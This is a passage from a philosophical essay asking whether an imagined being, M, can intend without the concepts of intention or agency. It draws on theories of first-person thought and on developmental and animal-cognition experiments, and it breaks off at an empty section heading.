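Someone who doubts that M has intentions may point out that M cannot report, regret or question them, or take responsibility for them. Each of these powers seems optional on its own, since a man who never regretted anything could still intend to catch a train. But perhaps a being that lacks all of them has no intentions, just as a piece of metal that nobody can spend, save or lend is not a coin. The objector can still accept that M acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its entry on agency that there may be genuine agents that are not capable of intentional action, and M could be such an agent, with unusually persistent desires.

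The comparison with a coin is misleading. A piece of metal is a coin because of what people can do with it, whereas the powers M lacks are mostly powers to do something with an intention that already exists. For example, a woman can report or later regret her intention to move to Lisbon only if she had that intention in the first place. The list of powers also omits the functions that Bratman thinks an intention has when nobody is discussing it, and M's plan serves those functions.

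McAdam (2007), in *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity*, makes a similar argument about a simpler power. He thinks philosophers have concentrated on deliberation, reflection and planning because these seem special to human beings, and have neglected the power to start and control one's own movements, which people share with bears and giraffes. The higher powers presuppose this one, so adding reflection to a theory that leaves out self-movement will not explain how an agent moves itself. We should therefore not assume that the most sophisticated thing an agent does is what makes the rest of its behaviour action. The argument does not settle the matter for M, since a bear can move itself without planning anything.

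The objector can still say that M's reasons are not its own, because it has never thought of them as reasons. Hurley rejects this objection in *Making Sense of Animals*. She points out that an agent that fails to get what it wants can try again or try some other means, and she thinks this is enough for its reasons to belong to the agent and not merely to some mechanism inside it. When M finds that its bucket leaks, it plugs the hole, and if that fails, it borrows a jar. Hurley's argument covers animals that do much less than M, so it supports the view that M acts for reasons of its own. It leaves open whether a plan for noon can belong to M in the same way at nine, before M has tried anything.

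Full agents use their extra powers less often than the objection suggests. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) writes, "Like my cat, I often simply do what I want to do", and adds that he is not then using an ability that only persons have. Much of what people plan is like this too. A man who decides at breakfast to buy stamps on his way home will probably buy them without ever thinking about the decision. The objector will answer, correctly, that the man could have thought about it, but still has to explain what this unused ability contributes to his intending to buy stamps, which is not obvious.

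The concept of intention probably helps a full agent mainly by giving him a way to correct his plans. Suppose M, which lacks the concept, quarrels with the neighbour one evening and decides to let her goats out at dawn. By dawn M is no longer angry, but it still has the plan, because plans tend to persist. A full agent could think "I decided that when I was angry" and reconsider for that reason alone. M will reconsider only if it notices something about the goats or the neighbour that prompts it to. Otherwise, it will open the gate. This is a serious defect, and it makes M a worse neighbour than someone who can look back on her decisions. But many human adults also act in the morning on a decision they made in anger the night before, without thinking about it again, and nobody concludes that they didn't intend to do it.

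## Does thinking "I" require thinking of oneself as an agent?

When M decides to let the goats out, its plan has the form "I to open the gate at dawn". We have let M think "I" from the start, since the thought doesn't mention agents. But perhaps nobody can think "I" without thinking of themselves as someone who does things. If so, M either has the concept of an agent after all or has no "I"-thoughts and therefore, on Castañeda's theory, no intentions.

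According to Lucy O'Brien's *Self-Knowing Agents* (2007), we can think "I" because we are agents. (Lilian O'Brien, who compared the hungry cat with the child, is a different philosopher.) M does act, so this account is a problem for M only if it also requires people to think of themselves as agents.

### Two gods who do not know which they are

A simple rule seems to explain the word "I": it refers to whoever produces it. If M says "I'm thirsty", M is talking about M, and if the neighbour says it, she is talking about herself. The rule also explains why anyone who uses "I" must be referring to himself.

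O'Brien thinks the rule leaves out the fact that a person who uses "I" knows he is talking about himself. She uses an example of David Lewis's, which Kapitan retells. One god lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna. Another lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Each knows every true proposition about their world, but neither knows which of the two he is. Suppose the god on the tallest mountain says "I throw down manna". He knows the rule and knows that the god on the tallest mountain spoke, so he can work out that this god referred to himself. But he still can't tell that he is that god.

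O'Brien's paper *Agency and the First Person* explains why "I" can't be defined as the word each person uses when he "knowingly and intentionally speaks of himself", a definition Anscombe considered. A man called NN may know that he is NN, and so knowingly think of himself when he thinks "NN is on earth", but this is not yet a first-person thought. If we add that he must think of himself *as himself*, the definition uses the first person to explain the first person.

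### The awareness that comes with acting

O'Brien's solution is that people have a special awareness of their own actions, which she calls agent's awareness. It comes from controlling an action, not from observing it. She counts judging, wondering and supposing as actions too. Suppose someone asks you what day it is, and you weigh the possible answers and judge that it is Tuesday. O'Brien thinks that weighing the answers and reaching a judgment is enough to make you aware of what you are doing, and of it as your own. Using "I" is also an action, so you are aware of producing it. Since you know that "I" refers to whoever produces it, you can know that you are referring to yourself.

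O'Brien compares "I" with "you". To use "you", a speaker needs to know that it refers to the person he is addressing and to have some awareness of that person, such as seeing her across the table. Seeing her does not involve thinking of her as "you". In the same way, agent's awareness must not already involve thinking of oneself as "I", or it could not help to explain how people come to do so. This is O'Brien's main reason for holding that the awareness is "both non-conceptual and non-perceptual in nature", as Debus (2015) quotes her in *Self-Knowing Agents, by Lucy O'Brien*.

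O'Brien supports the claim with the example of a woman who finds that her beliefs conflict and gives up not-Q. The change might happen through brain processes she knows nothing about, or she might think about her beliefs as beliefs. But O'Brien thinks the woman might also just consider P and Q, see what she could conclude, and conclude it. She would then be aware of what she was doing even if she could not ascribe a belief to herself.

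If O'Brien is right, M can be aware of closing the hole in the roof as its own doing, without having the concept of doing something. This would help answer the earlier objection that a being which revises its plans for reasons can't be wholly unaware of having them. *Understanding Baseless Self-Knowledge* finds a similar view in Boyle, whose account of belief suggested that objection. On this reading, our implicit awareness of our attitudes and actions is a basis for reflective self-knowledge but does not involve the concepts that such knowledge requires. If so, Boyle may be able to allow that M is aware of its intention and lacks only the concept of intention.

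It is less clear that O'Brien has shown that we have such an awareness. She argues that whoever weighs what to do is weighing "actions for her", and is therefore aware of the resulting action as hers. Debus replies that the phrase is ambiguous. The roof and the well are options for M in the sense that an observer could correctly describe them that way, but it doesn't follow that M thinks of them as its own. If M does, an opponent can say that it is already using a concept of itself, so the awareness is not primitive. This is a good objection to O'Brien's argument, but it does little to weaken the example of M, which has the concept "I". To do that, the opponent would have to show that thinking of an option as one's own also requires the concept of an agent.

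Howell, in his review *Self-Knowing Agents*, doubts that agency explains how we think "I". O'Brien says that a person is entitled to take an action as hers because only her own actions can follow immediately from her deliberation. But somebody else could deliberate in exactly the same way and act on it. So she must be conscious of this deliberation as hers, and Howell suspects that she may call it hers simply because it is conscious. When M has a toothache, it does not wonder whose toothache it is, even though having a toothache is not an action. If Howell is right, awareness of oneself comes before awareness of oneself acting, and thinking "I" depends even less on the concept of an agent.

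Thoughts that simply occur to people are also hard for O'Brien to explain. *Review of Self-Knowing Agents by Lucy O'Brien* (Butterfill, 2009) discusses a man who suddenly thinks that he himself should already be at the school gates. He has not weighed what to think, yet he knows that he is the one who should be there. O'Brien answers that such cases depend on others in which the person does exercise control. Butterfill finds this hard to judge without an account of the dependence, and suggests looking instead at how a person's judgements fit with her other thoughts and how her actions affect her plans. M would do well by that standard, since it would drop the broom and go if it suddenly thought "I should be at the well".

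### Does the rule require the concept of an agent?

O'Brien's requirements for mastering the rule threaten M more than agent's awareness does. As Kapitan reports them, a person must be able to communicate with others, to follow the rule rather than merely conform to it, and to intend to refer to herself. She must also have the concept of someone who produces "I" in speech or thought, which means having the concepts of a speaker and a thinker. She need not be able to state the rule or think of it as a rule.

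A being can intend to refer to itself without having the concept of intention. The concept of a speaker is more of a problem, because speakers do something. M might have this concept without the general concept of an agent, as a small child may have the concept of a dog before she has the concept of an animal. But producing "I" in the relevant sense takes more than making the sound. According to *Agency and the First Person*, a person who unintentionally causes a sound that others hear as "I" has not thereby referred to himself.

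Suppose the neighbour reads out a letter from her brother, which begins "I shall come on Tuesday". To know who is coming, M must realise that "I" refers to the brother, although the neighbour is speaking. M could probably do this without the idea of meaning something by a word, which is close to the concept of intention, though one could argue that it needs that idea. It might know that a letter tells you about the person who sent it, and that when a parrot says "I want a nut" nothing follows about what the parrot wants. But it would not understand odder cases, such as when the neighbour says "I" by a slip of the tongue. If mastering the rule includes understanding such slips, O'Brien's account rules M out.

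### Kapitan's objection

Kapitan thinks that O'Brien's explanation is circular. O'Brien grants that we still have to explain how a person is aware of the possibilities she weighs when deciding what to do, but doesn't pursue the matter. Kapitan does, using his choice between the bicycle and the car. Each option has the form "myself to do A at time t", so he is already thinking of himself in the first person before he decides.

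O'Brien might reply that "myself" expresses only the basic self-awareness that goes with all action. Kapitan finds this odd, because rationally assessing one's options suggests a fairly sophisticated awareness of what one is assessing. He adds that even if the reply works, it leaves O'Brien's theory with little to explain. Someone who already regards each option as hers will regard whichever one she decides to carry out as hers, so her decision can't be what made it hers.

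He also argues that the rule describes how people interpret "I" when they hear it, not how they come to think it. If a host says "I will bring you a beer if you stay for a while", his guest uses the rule to work out who will bring the beer. The guest then thinks "He'll bring me a beer if I stay", in which the host is "he", not "I". But the host was already thinking of himself as "I", which is partly why he spoke. He did not find an "I" in his mind and then work out that he had produced it. The rule matters to him only because he wants the guest to understand him.

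This objection seems decisive against the rule as an explanation of how anyone arrives at an "I"-thought. *Agency and the First Person* contains a version of O'Brien's view that is less vulnerable to it, because the thinker doesn't have to apply a rule to something he has already produced. Whoever acts also changes himself. For example, a man who jumps is both the one who jumps and the one who rises. Thinking "I" is an act of the form "x refers to x", so whoever performs it is the one it refers to. According to the paper, the act itself secures this, not some further attitude to the act. M would have to understand its own "I", but would not have to think of itself as performing an act of referring.

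### The experiencer at the point of origin

Kapitan's own account leaves action out. When M stands in its doorway, the well is ahead, the grain is behind, and the goats are getting closer. These relations all converge on one place, which Kapitan calls the point of origin of M's perspective. To think "I", he holds, is to apply the concept "I" to a self-aware experiencer located there. At that place, M is immediately aware of a brief event of experiencing, which unites what it sees, hears and feels into one perspective. "I" can refer to what is there at that moment or, through it, to something that lasts longer, much as someone can point to a dot on a map and say "this city". In M's plan to fetch water at noon, "I" must refer to something that lasts longer, because a momentary experience can't carry out the plan.

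A drawback of Kapitan's account is that it gives up O'Brien's view that people can refer to themselves as "I" without identifying themselves. It is also open to an objection that O'Brien made to Christopher Peacocke, who explained "I" as "the one who is the thinker of these thoughts". If "these" means "my", the explanation is circular, and if it doesn't, nothing guarantees that the thinker is oneself. We can similarly ask Kapitan *whose* perspective has the experiencer at its origin. He can reply that M does not have to choose between perspectives, because it is aware of only one from within. This reply is plausible, though it treats being aware of something from within as basic.

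If Kapitan is right, thinking "I" doesn't require any concept of agency. Even a being that only observed the world could do it. M doesn't need the concept of an experiencer either, since it can apply "I" to an experiencer without thinking of it as one. Kapitan says that every agent, and perhaps every living thing, must have a rudimentary ability to distinguish itself from its surroundings, or it could not go after what it needs; but a cow has this ability without having the concept of an agent.

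Anderson and Perlis, in *The roots of self-awareness*, offer a reason why an experiencer's "I" should have a special connection with action. They discuss John Perry's story of following a trail of sugar round a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn bag, until he realised that he was making the mess himself. They argue that a mental symbol stands for oneself because of how it connects with whatever produces one's actions, and that the word "I" is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. M's "I" has the right connection, because "I to fetch water now" sends M to the well and "the neighbour to fetch water now" does not. The connection has to exist, but M doesn't have to think about it.

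### What perception and movement supply

M also needs to be able to acquire the concept "I". A review of Bermúdez's *The Paradox of Self-Consciousness* (1998) sets out two claims that together seem to make this impossible for anyone. The first is that we must explain the ability to use "I" by the ability to think first-person thoughts. The second is that we can explain the ability to think a kind of thought only by the ability to express it in language. Bermúdez avoids this circularity by arguing that some first-person thoughts are non-conceptual and so do not depend on language.

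Musholt's *Nonconceptual Self-Consciousness?* lists the features by which Bermúdez recognises first-person thoughts. Such a thought refers to the thinker, and not by accident. It bears directly on action. The thinker also can't be mistaken about whom it concerns, in the way Mach was when he took his own reflection for another man. Bermúdez finds these features in vision and in our sense of our own limbs. For instance, M sees the bucket as within reach, which concerns M as well as the bucket.

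Musholt replies that perception can carry information about M's position without representing M, much as someone can say "It's raining" without mentioning where. M can therefore have a perspective without representing it. On her view, M first represents itself when it applies a self-concept to what it perceives, as in "I can reach the bucket". Either view is compatible with M's case, since neither derives the first person from the concept of an agent. *Self-concernment without self-reference* defends the older view that self-consciousness requires self-concepts, and M meets that requirement too because it has a self-concept.

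A thought such as "I am fetching water" ascribes an action to the thinker, so it might depend on more than "I can reach the bucket" does. Many cognitive scientists think such judgements rest on the sense of agency, a basic feeling of starting and controlling an action. Bermúdez (2018), in *First Person Awareness of Agency*, thinks it explains little to say that we judge we are acting because we feel we are acting. He tries to explain the feeling in terms of simpler kinds of awareness, adding them one at a time.

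Bermúdez begins with awareness of a movement and of its goal. In an experiment by Farrer and colleagues, people wearing a glove tapped two fingers alternately while watching a delayed video of their hand. The researchers told them, falsely, that the video sometimes showed someone else. The participants kept changing their minds about whose hand it was, although they could feel their movements and knew the goal. Bermúdez concludes that a person must also be aware of an intention to reach the goal by making the movement.

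Bermúdez then adds awareness of control as a condition, citing an experiment by Haggard and Clark. When people move a finger voluntarily and hear a tone a quarter of a second later, they judge the two events to be closer together than they are. This effect disappeared when magnetic stimulation of the brain moved the finger before they could, even though they had intended to move it. Bermúdez suggests that they lacked awareness of control. One may doubt this, because a twitch caused by a magnetic coil hardly seems to be a movement with a goal. If it isn't, his original condition already fails, and the experiment doesn't show that awareness of control is a separate condition.

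For M, the condition that matters is awareness of an intention. M can judge "I am fetching water" on the basis that Bermúdez describes only if this awareness does not require the concept of intention. He says that being aware of an intention is, at a minimum, being aware that one is making, or will make, a movement to reach a goal. M knows that it is lowering the bucket to get water. Bermúdez also remarks that someone can be aware of a car travelling towards Houston without being aware that it is going there. M may likewise be aware of an intention without being aware that it is one.

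### Agents who think only "we"

In *Rational Agency without Self-Knowledge*, Roelofs argues for the converse separation, that one can be an agent without thinking "I". He imagines a couple, Alfie and Bettie, who want to stop thinking of themselves singly. Implants connect their brains, and they come to regard their two bodies much as other people regard their limbs. Bettie thinks "we don't need bread", but she is corrected at once because Alfie knows that they do. She concludes that they should get some with the Alfie body, which is near the shop, and Alfie walks to the bread aisle. Neither of them needs to know which of the two he or she is.

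For this to work, each must be able to move the other's body and change the other's beliefs as directly as their own. They must also share their evidence and be so close that it makes no difference to their reasons which of them gains or loses. Roelofs argues that "we" could then do what "I" does for other people. If someone asked Alfie why he was walking to the bread aisle, he might not know that he was the one walking, but he could say why they were doing it. Castañeda would have to write the intention as "we to get bread".

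A critic may say that only one agent is left, a couple that uses "we" to mean "I". Roelofs agrees that the couple is an agent and that "we" works as its "I", but he denies that Alfie and Bettie have therefore stopped being agents. Even if he is right, this does not show that M, a being that has "I" but lacks the concept of an agent, is possible. Alfie and Bettie can think of themselves together as agents, and what they lack is "I".

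Roelofs helps M more by pointing out that a being could have the concept "I" without any concepts of mental states, even if "I" can be defined as something like "the thinker of this thought". A child who says "I" before she can ascribe mental states to herself uses the same concept as she will later, only with less sophistication. Whoever thinks "I" is a thinker. If thinking "I" still doesn't require the concept of a thinker, we would need a special argument to show that it requires the concept of an agent.

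### Thinking "I" and saying it

O'Brien requires that whoever uses "I" have the concept of its producer. This requirement would supply such an argument if that concept includes the concept of an agent. Kapitan's view allows for M because he rejects the requirement in the case of thought, on the grounds that a person thinks "I" without first asking who is thinking it. Howell, Musholt and Roelofs also allow for M, since none of them makes understanding "I" depend on understanding what it is to produce a thought. The disagreement about M therefore depends on whether to accept O'Brien's requirement, and Kapitan's example of the host and the guest is a good reason to reject it.

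But Kapitan accepts that people need the rule to talk to each other, and M talks to its neighbour. M can think "I to fetch water" without the concept of a speaker, but it can't tell her "I'm going to the well" and expect her to know who is going without some grasp of who is speaking. If the concept of a speaker includes the concept of an agent, M's defender would have to accept that M can't have these conversations. M could still plan to fetch water, but if complicated thoughts require language, it couldn't work out what to do about the roof.

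## What children and animals show

The case for M would be stronger if some real creature had intentions before it had the concept of intention, or without ever acquiring it. We would need evidence that the creature intends something and that it cannot think of an intention as an intention. Children are promising because they eventually acquire the concept, so psychologists can study whether they have intentions first. Many animals probably never acquire it, but it is harder to tell whether they intend anything.

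### Pulling a cloth to get a toy

Suppose a toy is out of a baby's reach but lies on a cloth whose near edge she can grasp. If she pulls the cloth and picks up the toy, she may have pulled it to get the toy. Or she may have pulled it because she likes pulling cloths, and then noticed the toy beside her hand.

The psychologist Peter Willatts designed experiments to tell these cases apart. In *The stage-IV infant's solution of problems requiring the use of supports* (1984), nine-month-olds chose the support that would bring them a novel object rather than a familiar one, while six-month-olds chose at random. The nine-month-olds also removed a barrier and then used a support to get an object, but they ignored the support if the object was not on it. Babies who just liked pulling would presumably have pulled it anyway. In a study published in 1999, Willatts found that babies mostly learn to pull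 a cloth to get the toy between six and eight months.

A sceptic can say that the babies have only learned an association. Pulling a cloth with a toy on it has brought them toys before, so the sight of a toy on a cloth now makes them pull. This explanation is less natural when they have to remove a barrier first, though they might have learned that step separately. The toy also stays near them throughout. Even if a baby intends to get it, her intention may guide her for only a few seconds, whereas M has to be settled at nine o'clock on what it will do at noon.

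### Meaning to hit a target

Until they are about four, children often answer poorly when psychologists ask them what somebody intended. Phillips, Baron-Cohen and Rutter (1998), in *Understanding Intention in normal development and in autism*, studied this with a shooting game. A child said which coloured target she was aiming at and fired a toy gun. The experimenters controlled which target fell, and only some targets held prizes, so she could win a prize after missing her chosen target or get nothing after hitting it.

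A child might aim at a red target but knock down a green one with a prize in it. If she can distinguish what she intended from what pleased her, she will say that she meant to hit the red one. Phillips and colleagues found that four-year-olds had more difficulty than five-year-olds recognising accidental outcomes.

In *Young Children's Understanding of Intention*, Feinfield and colleagues (1999) used stories to separate intention from desire. In a typical story, a boy wants to go to one place but sets off for another because his mother told him to, then ends up at the first place by mistake. Four-year-olds could often say where he had been trying to go, while three-year-olds tended to give an answer that matched what he wanted or what happened.

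If babies intend to get the toy at nine months and acquire the concept of intention at about four years, they intend things without it for about three years. Near the end of that period they are a lot like M. A three-year-old says "I", announces "I'm going to make a tower", and may refuse a biscuit until the tower is finished.

But a child who gives the wrong answer may still have the concept of intention, because the shooting game also requires her to remember her aim after seeing the prize and to admit that she missed. In *The Priority of Intentional Action*, Levy reviews experiments in which children of three, and in some cases about two, distinguished intentional from unintentional actions. Levy adds that even these tasks require some language and self-control, and probably rely on an understanding that children acquire much earlier.

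### What babies expect of a reaching hand

Babies look longer at events they do not expect, so psychologists can study their expectations before they can talk. Amanda Woodward (1998) showed five-month-olds a hand reaching for a ball, with a teddy bear on the other side of the stage. She then swapped the toys. The babies looked longer when the hand repeated its old movement and grasped the bear than when it went to the new place and grasped the ball. They seem to have expected the hand to go after the same toy. In a follow-up experiment with six-month-olds, Woodward found no such difference when a hand dropped backwards onto the toy instead of grasping it.

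A baby might notice that a movement leads to a ball without any idea that the person has the ball in mind. Failed attempts are more informative, because the child never sees the intended result. Andrew Meltzoff (1995) let 18-month-olds watch an adult try and fail to pull a toy dumbbell apart. When given the dumbbell, they pulled it apart about as often as children who had seen the adult succeed. Children did so less often after watching a mechanical device make the same unsuccessful movements. Meltzoff concluded that the children understood the adult's behaviour, but not the machine's, in terms of goals and intentions.

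Huang, Heyes and colleagues examined whether the children might have learned about the dumbbell rather than the adult's intention. Seeing someone tug at both ends draws attention to the ends, and a child who tugs there will pull the dumbbell apart whatever she thinks the adult wanted. Bellagamba and Tomasello (1999) replicated Meltzoff's result with 18-month-olds, but found that 12-month-olds seldom completed an action they had seen fail.

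Brandone and Wellman (2009) measured how long younger babies looked at a hand reaching for a ball. The hand reached over a barrier and fell short, and then the experimenters removed the barrier. Babies of 10 and 12 months looked longer if the hand still curved through the air than if it went straight to the ball, which suggests that they had worked out what the failed reach was for. Eight-month-olds did so only if they had first seen the hand succeed.

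If these babies understand intentions, they begin to do so very soon after they start using supports, such as cloths, to get toys. In *Pulling out the intentional structure of action*, Sommerville and Woodward (2005) compared how babies pulled a cloth to get a toy with how they understood somebody else doing it. The 12-month-olds understood that the other person was after the toy. Among the 10-month-olds, this understanding was related to how well they could do the task themselves. Perhaps doing the task teaches babies to understand it, in which case they intend shortly before they have the concept of intention. Or perhaps one underlying ability explains both.

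### Goals and proto-intentions

György Gergely and Gergely Csibra doubt that one-year-olds need to think about minds. In an experiment by Gergely and colleagues (1995), babies watched a small circle jump over a rectangle to reach a large circle. When the rectangle was gone, they looked longer if the small circle still jumped than if it went straight across. Gergely and Csibra's explanation is that babies relate a movement to its end state and the obstacles in between, and expect the movement to be efficient. Babies can do this without thinking that the circle wants or intends anything.

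An even simpler explanation is that babies have learned rules about how things move, such as that a hand will keep reaching for the same object. Levy objects that this explanation needs a separate rule for almost every experiment, and that some of the movements are so unusual that babies have had little chance to learn a rule for them. This is a good reason to think babies track goals, but it doesn't show that they also think about states of mind.

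In *Ascribing Proto-Intentions*, Brozzo defends a position between these views and the view that babies ascribe intentions. She discusses an experiment by Behne and colleagues (2005), in which an adult failed to hand over an object because she was either unwilling or clumsy. Babies aged nine months and older were more impatient with the unwilling adult, while six-month-olds reacted the same way to both. Brozzo thinks that the older babies may be ascribing a state of mind to the adult, but doubts that it is an intention.

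Brozzo's doubt comes from Bratman's requirement that a person's intentions should be consistent with each other and with her beliefs. Brozzo gives the example of someone who plans to spend tomorrow writing and is then invited for a walk in the countryside. Her book is overdue, but her doctor has told her to exercise, and there is no fixed limit to what else could be relevant. Brozzo thinks that babies could not keep track of all this, and that even adults don't need to when they distinguish between someone who is clumsy and someone who is unwilling.

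She therefore introduces proto-intentions, which also represent an outcome and cause movement towards it, but have to be consistent with much less:

- other proto-intentions of the same individual that are linked to it as means or end;
- what the individual knows about how to reach the outcome in the present circumstances.

A proto-intention to take the straight path to somebody, for example, should fit with the intention to reach her and with whether the path is clear, but it need not fit with plans for tomorrow. Brozzo suggests that some creatures both have such states and ascribe them to others.

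This proposal helps M's defender explain how a one-year-old can understand other people quite well without the concept of intention. But an opponent can use it to argue that if the baby can ascribe only proto-intentions, she may have only proto-intentions herself. Her pulling the cloth would then be no evidence that anyone can intend without the concept. M's plan is not a proto-intention, because M gives up the trip to the well in view of the rain, the grain and the harvest.

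Brozzo's reason for denying that babies have the concept of intention may also set too high a standard. A child can understand that her father has promised her a story, and be cross if he forgets, long before she knows which circumstances excuse people from their promises. She might similarly have a simple concept of intention without knowing everything an intention should be consistent with.

### Which concept comes first?

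Levy uses the research on babies to argue against the usual order of explanation, on which we understand intentional action as movement that an intention has caused in the right way. One concept is prior to another, for Levy, if recognising cases of the second depends on being able to recognise cases of the first, but not the other way round. The argument has four premises:

1. If children grasp acting intentionally before they grasp intending, the concept of acting intentionally is prior, unless neither concept is prior or the concepts change too much as children grow up.
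2. Children do grasp acting intentionally first.
3. The concepts do not change in that way.
4. It is not the case that neither is prior.

For the second premise, Levy says that babies grasp intentional action at three to six months and intention at about ten months, basing the later age on failed attempts like the one over the barrier. For the third, Levy cites a study in which adults described films like those shown to babies. The adults used words for intentional action in 75 per cent of the scenes where babies saw a goal and in 13 per cent of the scenes where babies did not. For the fourth, Levy argues that the two concepts can't depend on each other, because they emerge at different times, and that hardly anyone believes they are unconnected.

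The second premise is the least secure. A sunflower follows the sun without acting intentionally, so a baby could see that a movement has a goal without seeing it as intentional. Levy replies that babies also recognise agents, as things that start moving by themselves and make other things move. In one experiment, babies watched a beanbag fly over a barrier, and looked longer if a hand then appeared on the side where it landed rather than the side it came from. They did not do this when a toy train appeared instead of a hand. So babies may think of an intentional action as something an agent does that has a goal.

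It is less clear that ten-month-olds grasp intending in Levy's sense, which is being in a plan-like state formed in advance. To understand a hand that reaches for a ball and falls short, a baby needs to see only what the person is trying to do now. Children may not understand until well after their first birthday that someone can have already decided to do something later. That would make the gap longer and strengthen Levy's conclusion, but it would also mean that the experiments have not shown when the gap ends.

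Levy's conclusion is about concepts, so it doesn't show that babies can act intentionally before they can intend. It does suggest that M could understand much of what its neighbour does without the concept of intention. But M is also supposed to lack the concept of an agent, which Levy thinks babies have in rudimentary form at about six months. A being that can reason about the harvest but lacks a concept that babies have would be very strange, though not contradictory.

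### Rats that have gone off their food

Animals can also adjust what they do to what they want. In *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food while giving them another kind free. They then put each rat off one of the foods by following it with an injection that caused nausea. When the rats were next allowed to press the lever, they got no food, so they could not learn anything new about the effects of pressing. Rats that had been put off the food they used to earn pressed less than rats that had been put off the free food.

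The rats seem to have pressed less because they knew which food pressing brought and no longer wanted it. If training had only created a habit of pressing at the sight of the lever, the nausea should have made no difference. But Adams (1982) found that while rats trained with about 100 rewarded presses pressed less once the food had made them ill, those trained with about 500 kept pressing regardless. The same movement may therefore be directed at a goal in one rat and be a habit in another.

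Hurley describes a further complication, from work by Heyes and Dickinson. When rats have learned that sugar makes them ill, they become less ready to approach the place where it arrives, but they do not press the lever for it less until they have tasted it again. When pressing no longer brings food, the rats press less, but they keep approaching the feeder even if approaching makes the food disappear. Heyes and Dickinson conclude that pressing is an intentional action and approaching is not, since only pressing responds both to what the rat wants and to what it has learned about how to get it.

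An opponent can accept these results and say that the rat has a desire for food and something like a belief about the lever. Davidson would deny that it has even the belief. Neither description implies that the rat has settled on doing anything, and it can respond to food and levers in this way without planning to press the lever tomorrow.

### Saving a tool for later

Research on apes and ravens comes closer to showing planning. In *Apes Save Tools for Future Use*, Mulcahy and Call (2006) taught bonobos and orangutans to use a tool to get a reward out of an apparatus. They then blocked the apparatus and left each ape with two suitable tools and six unsuitable ones. After a few minutes the ape had to go to another room, and a keeper cleared away any tools left behind. An hour later the ape could return, but it could get the reward only if it had taken a suitable tool and brought it back.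 The apes did this more often than chance would predict, though not always. Two of them also did it after an overnight wait.

In *Ravens Parallel Great Apes in Flexible Planning for Tool-Use and Bartering*, Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) taught five ravens to drop a stone into a box, which released food. Later, with no box in sight, the ravens could choose one object from a tray. They chose the stone in about four trials out of five, and used it when the box appeared 15 minutes later. They did about as well when the delay was 17 hours, and also learned to save a token that they could exchange for food.

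An ape may take the tool because it is going to use it in an hour, much as M puts the bucket back by the door. Another possible explanation is that the animals had come to like the tools, as people like money, because the tools had already brought them food many times. They may then have picked whatever they liked best at the time. Lind (2018), in *What Can Associative Learning Do for Planning?*, simulated a learner that chooses objects by the value they have acquired through earlier rewards. The learner had no representation of the future, yet produced results much like those of the apes and ravens.

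Mulcahy and Call had tried to rule out a similar explanation. In a further experiment, the apparatus was missing when the apes came back, but they still got a reward if they brought the right tool. The apes did worse. This suggests that they were not just learning to carry tools, but it doesn't rule out that they had already come to value a tool they had used successfully.

M's imagined behavior would be better evidence of planning. M stays near the well and keeps the bucket free, but stops doing both when it sees the clouds, even though it likes the bucket as much as before. An experimenter could look for something similar by letting an ape learn, before it chooses a tool, that the apparatus is permanently gone. If the ape then left the tool behind, its behavior would be harder to explain by the value the tool had acquired, though a critic could reply that the absence of the apparatus had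 lowered that value.

### Reasons that work only in some places

Hurley thinks philosophers ask too much of animals because they assume action works like belief. She agrees that a creature has full conceptual abilities only if it can take a thought apart and use the parts in any context. But she holds that a creature without these abilities can still act for reasons of its own, if it can combine its ends with different means and can make mistakes. Its reasons may guide its actions in one setting but not in another, giving it "islands of practical rationality".

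Her clearest example is a chimpanzee called Sheba. Sarah Boysen let Sheba point at one of two dishes of sweets, then gave the sweets in that dish to another chimpanzee and the rest to Sheba. Sheba kept pointing at the dish with more sweets, and so kept getting fewer. When Boysen replaced the sweets with numerals that Sheba had already learned, Sheba immediately began pointing at the smaller number and got more sweets. But she went back to pointing at the larger amount when the real sweets returned.

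Hurley thinks a later experiment counts against the explanation that Sheba knew what to do all along but couldn't stop herself from reaching for sweets. Five chimpanzees had to choose between a numeral and real sweets, a choice in which the temptation should have been greatest. Three did as well as they did with numerals alone. Hurley admits the evidence is not decisive, but says she needs only the possibility that an animal has a reason in one context that it cannot use in another.

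The requirement that mistakes be possible is harder to meet. A thermostat can reach the same temperature in different ways, but nothing determines whether it has failed at pursuing one target or succeeded at pursuing another. Hurley thinks an animal is different because its control over its behavior is more complex and has evolved functions. She concedes this argument is not conclusive, but adds that having concepts would not solve the problem either, since philosophers also struggle to explain what makes it true that a person following a rule has made a mistake.

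Even if Hurley is right, the animals she discusses mostly act on what they currently perceive, so they are weak evidence that M already has an intention at nine.

### Megan and the light box

In *Chimps as secret agents*, Arruda and Povinelli (2015) try to show, without relying on non-conceptual thought, that chimpanzees are agents. They begin with humans. Jumping at a loud noise is "reason-devoid", because the person does not jump for a reason. At the other extreme, a man who has chosen a cane to hook down a bag of flour, knowing that he needs the flour for a cake, performs a "reason-considered" action. They think that much of what people do falls in between, and they call these actions "reason-directed". For example, someone who drives home while thinking about something else stops at red lights and avoids pedestrians without considering her reasons for doing so.

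They call an action reason-directed if it has a goal and something like a belief and a desire explains it at least as well as a reflex or an accident would, but the agent does not consider that belief and desire as her reasons. They argue that chimpanzees can act this way because these animals can prefer one thing to another, keep track of relevant facts, and direct their bodies towards what they prefer.

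Arruda and Povinelli illustrate this with a chimpanzee called Megan, who had learned to lift a box onto a platform for a slice of banana. After four trials with a 7-kilogram box, the experimenters gave her one that looked the same but weighed 1.5 kilograms. She lifted it much too high, a mistake people also make, then brought it down onto the platform. Over the next few trials her lifts became lower. They conclude that she was aiming to put the box on the platform and had not expected her arm to fly up.

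Megan recovered and still put the box where it belonged, which is better evidence that she had an aim than the mistake itself. If her nervous system sets the force of each lift by the weight of the last box, her arm will fly up whether or not she has an aim.

Arruda and Povinelli criticise Hurley for making agency depend on the ability to carry reasons from one context to another. They point out that the chimpanzee Megan had learned to get food with hooked sticks, yet when the task changed slightly, she would still choose a stick whose hook bent uselessly. This criticism seems to misread Hurley, who says that an animal may lack this ability and still have reasons for what it does. Megan's trouble with the hooks looks like a good example of what Hurley calls an island of practical rationality.

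M has no obvious place in their classification. They hold that anyone who explicitly considers her reasons must be thinking about them as reasons. But when M compares rotten grain with a half-empty jar, it explicitly considers what is in fact its reason for closing the roof, and it thinks about this as a fact about grain, not as a reason. M therefore does more than the absent-minded driver but less than they require of the man with the flour.

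### When both sides accept the same results

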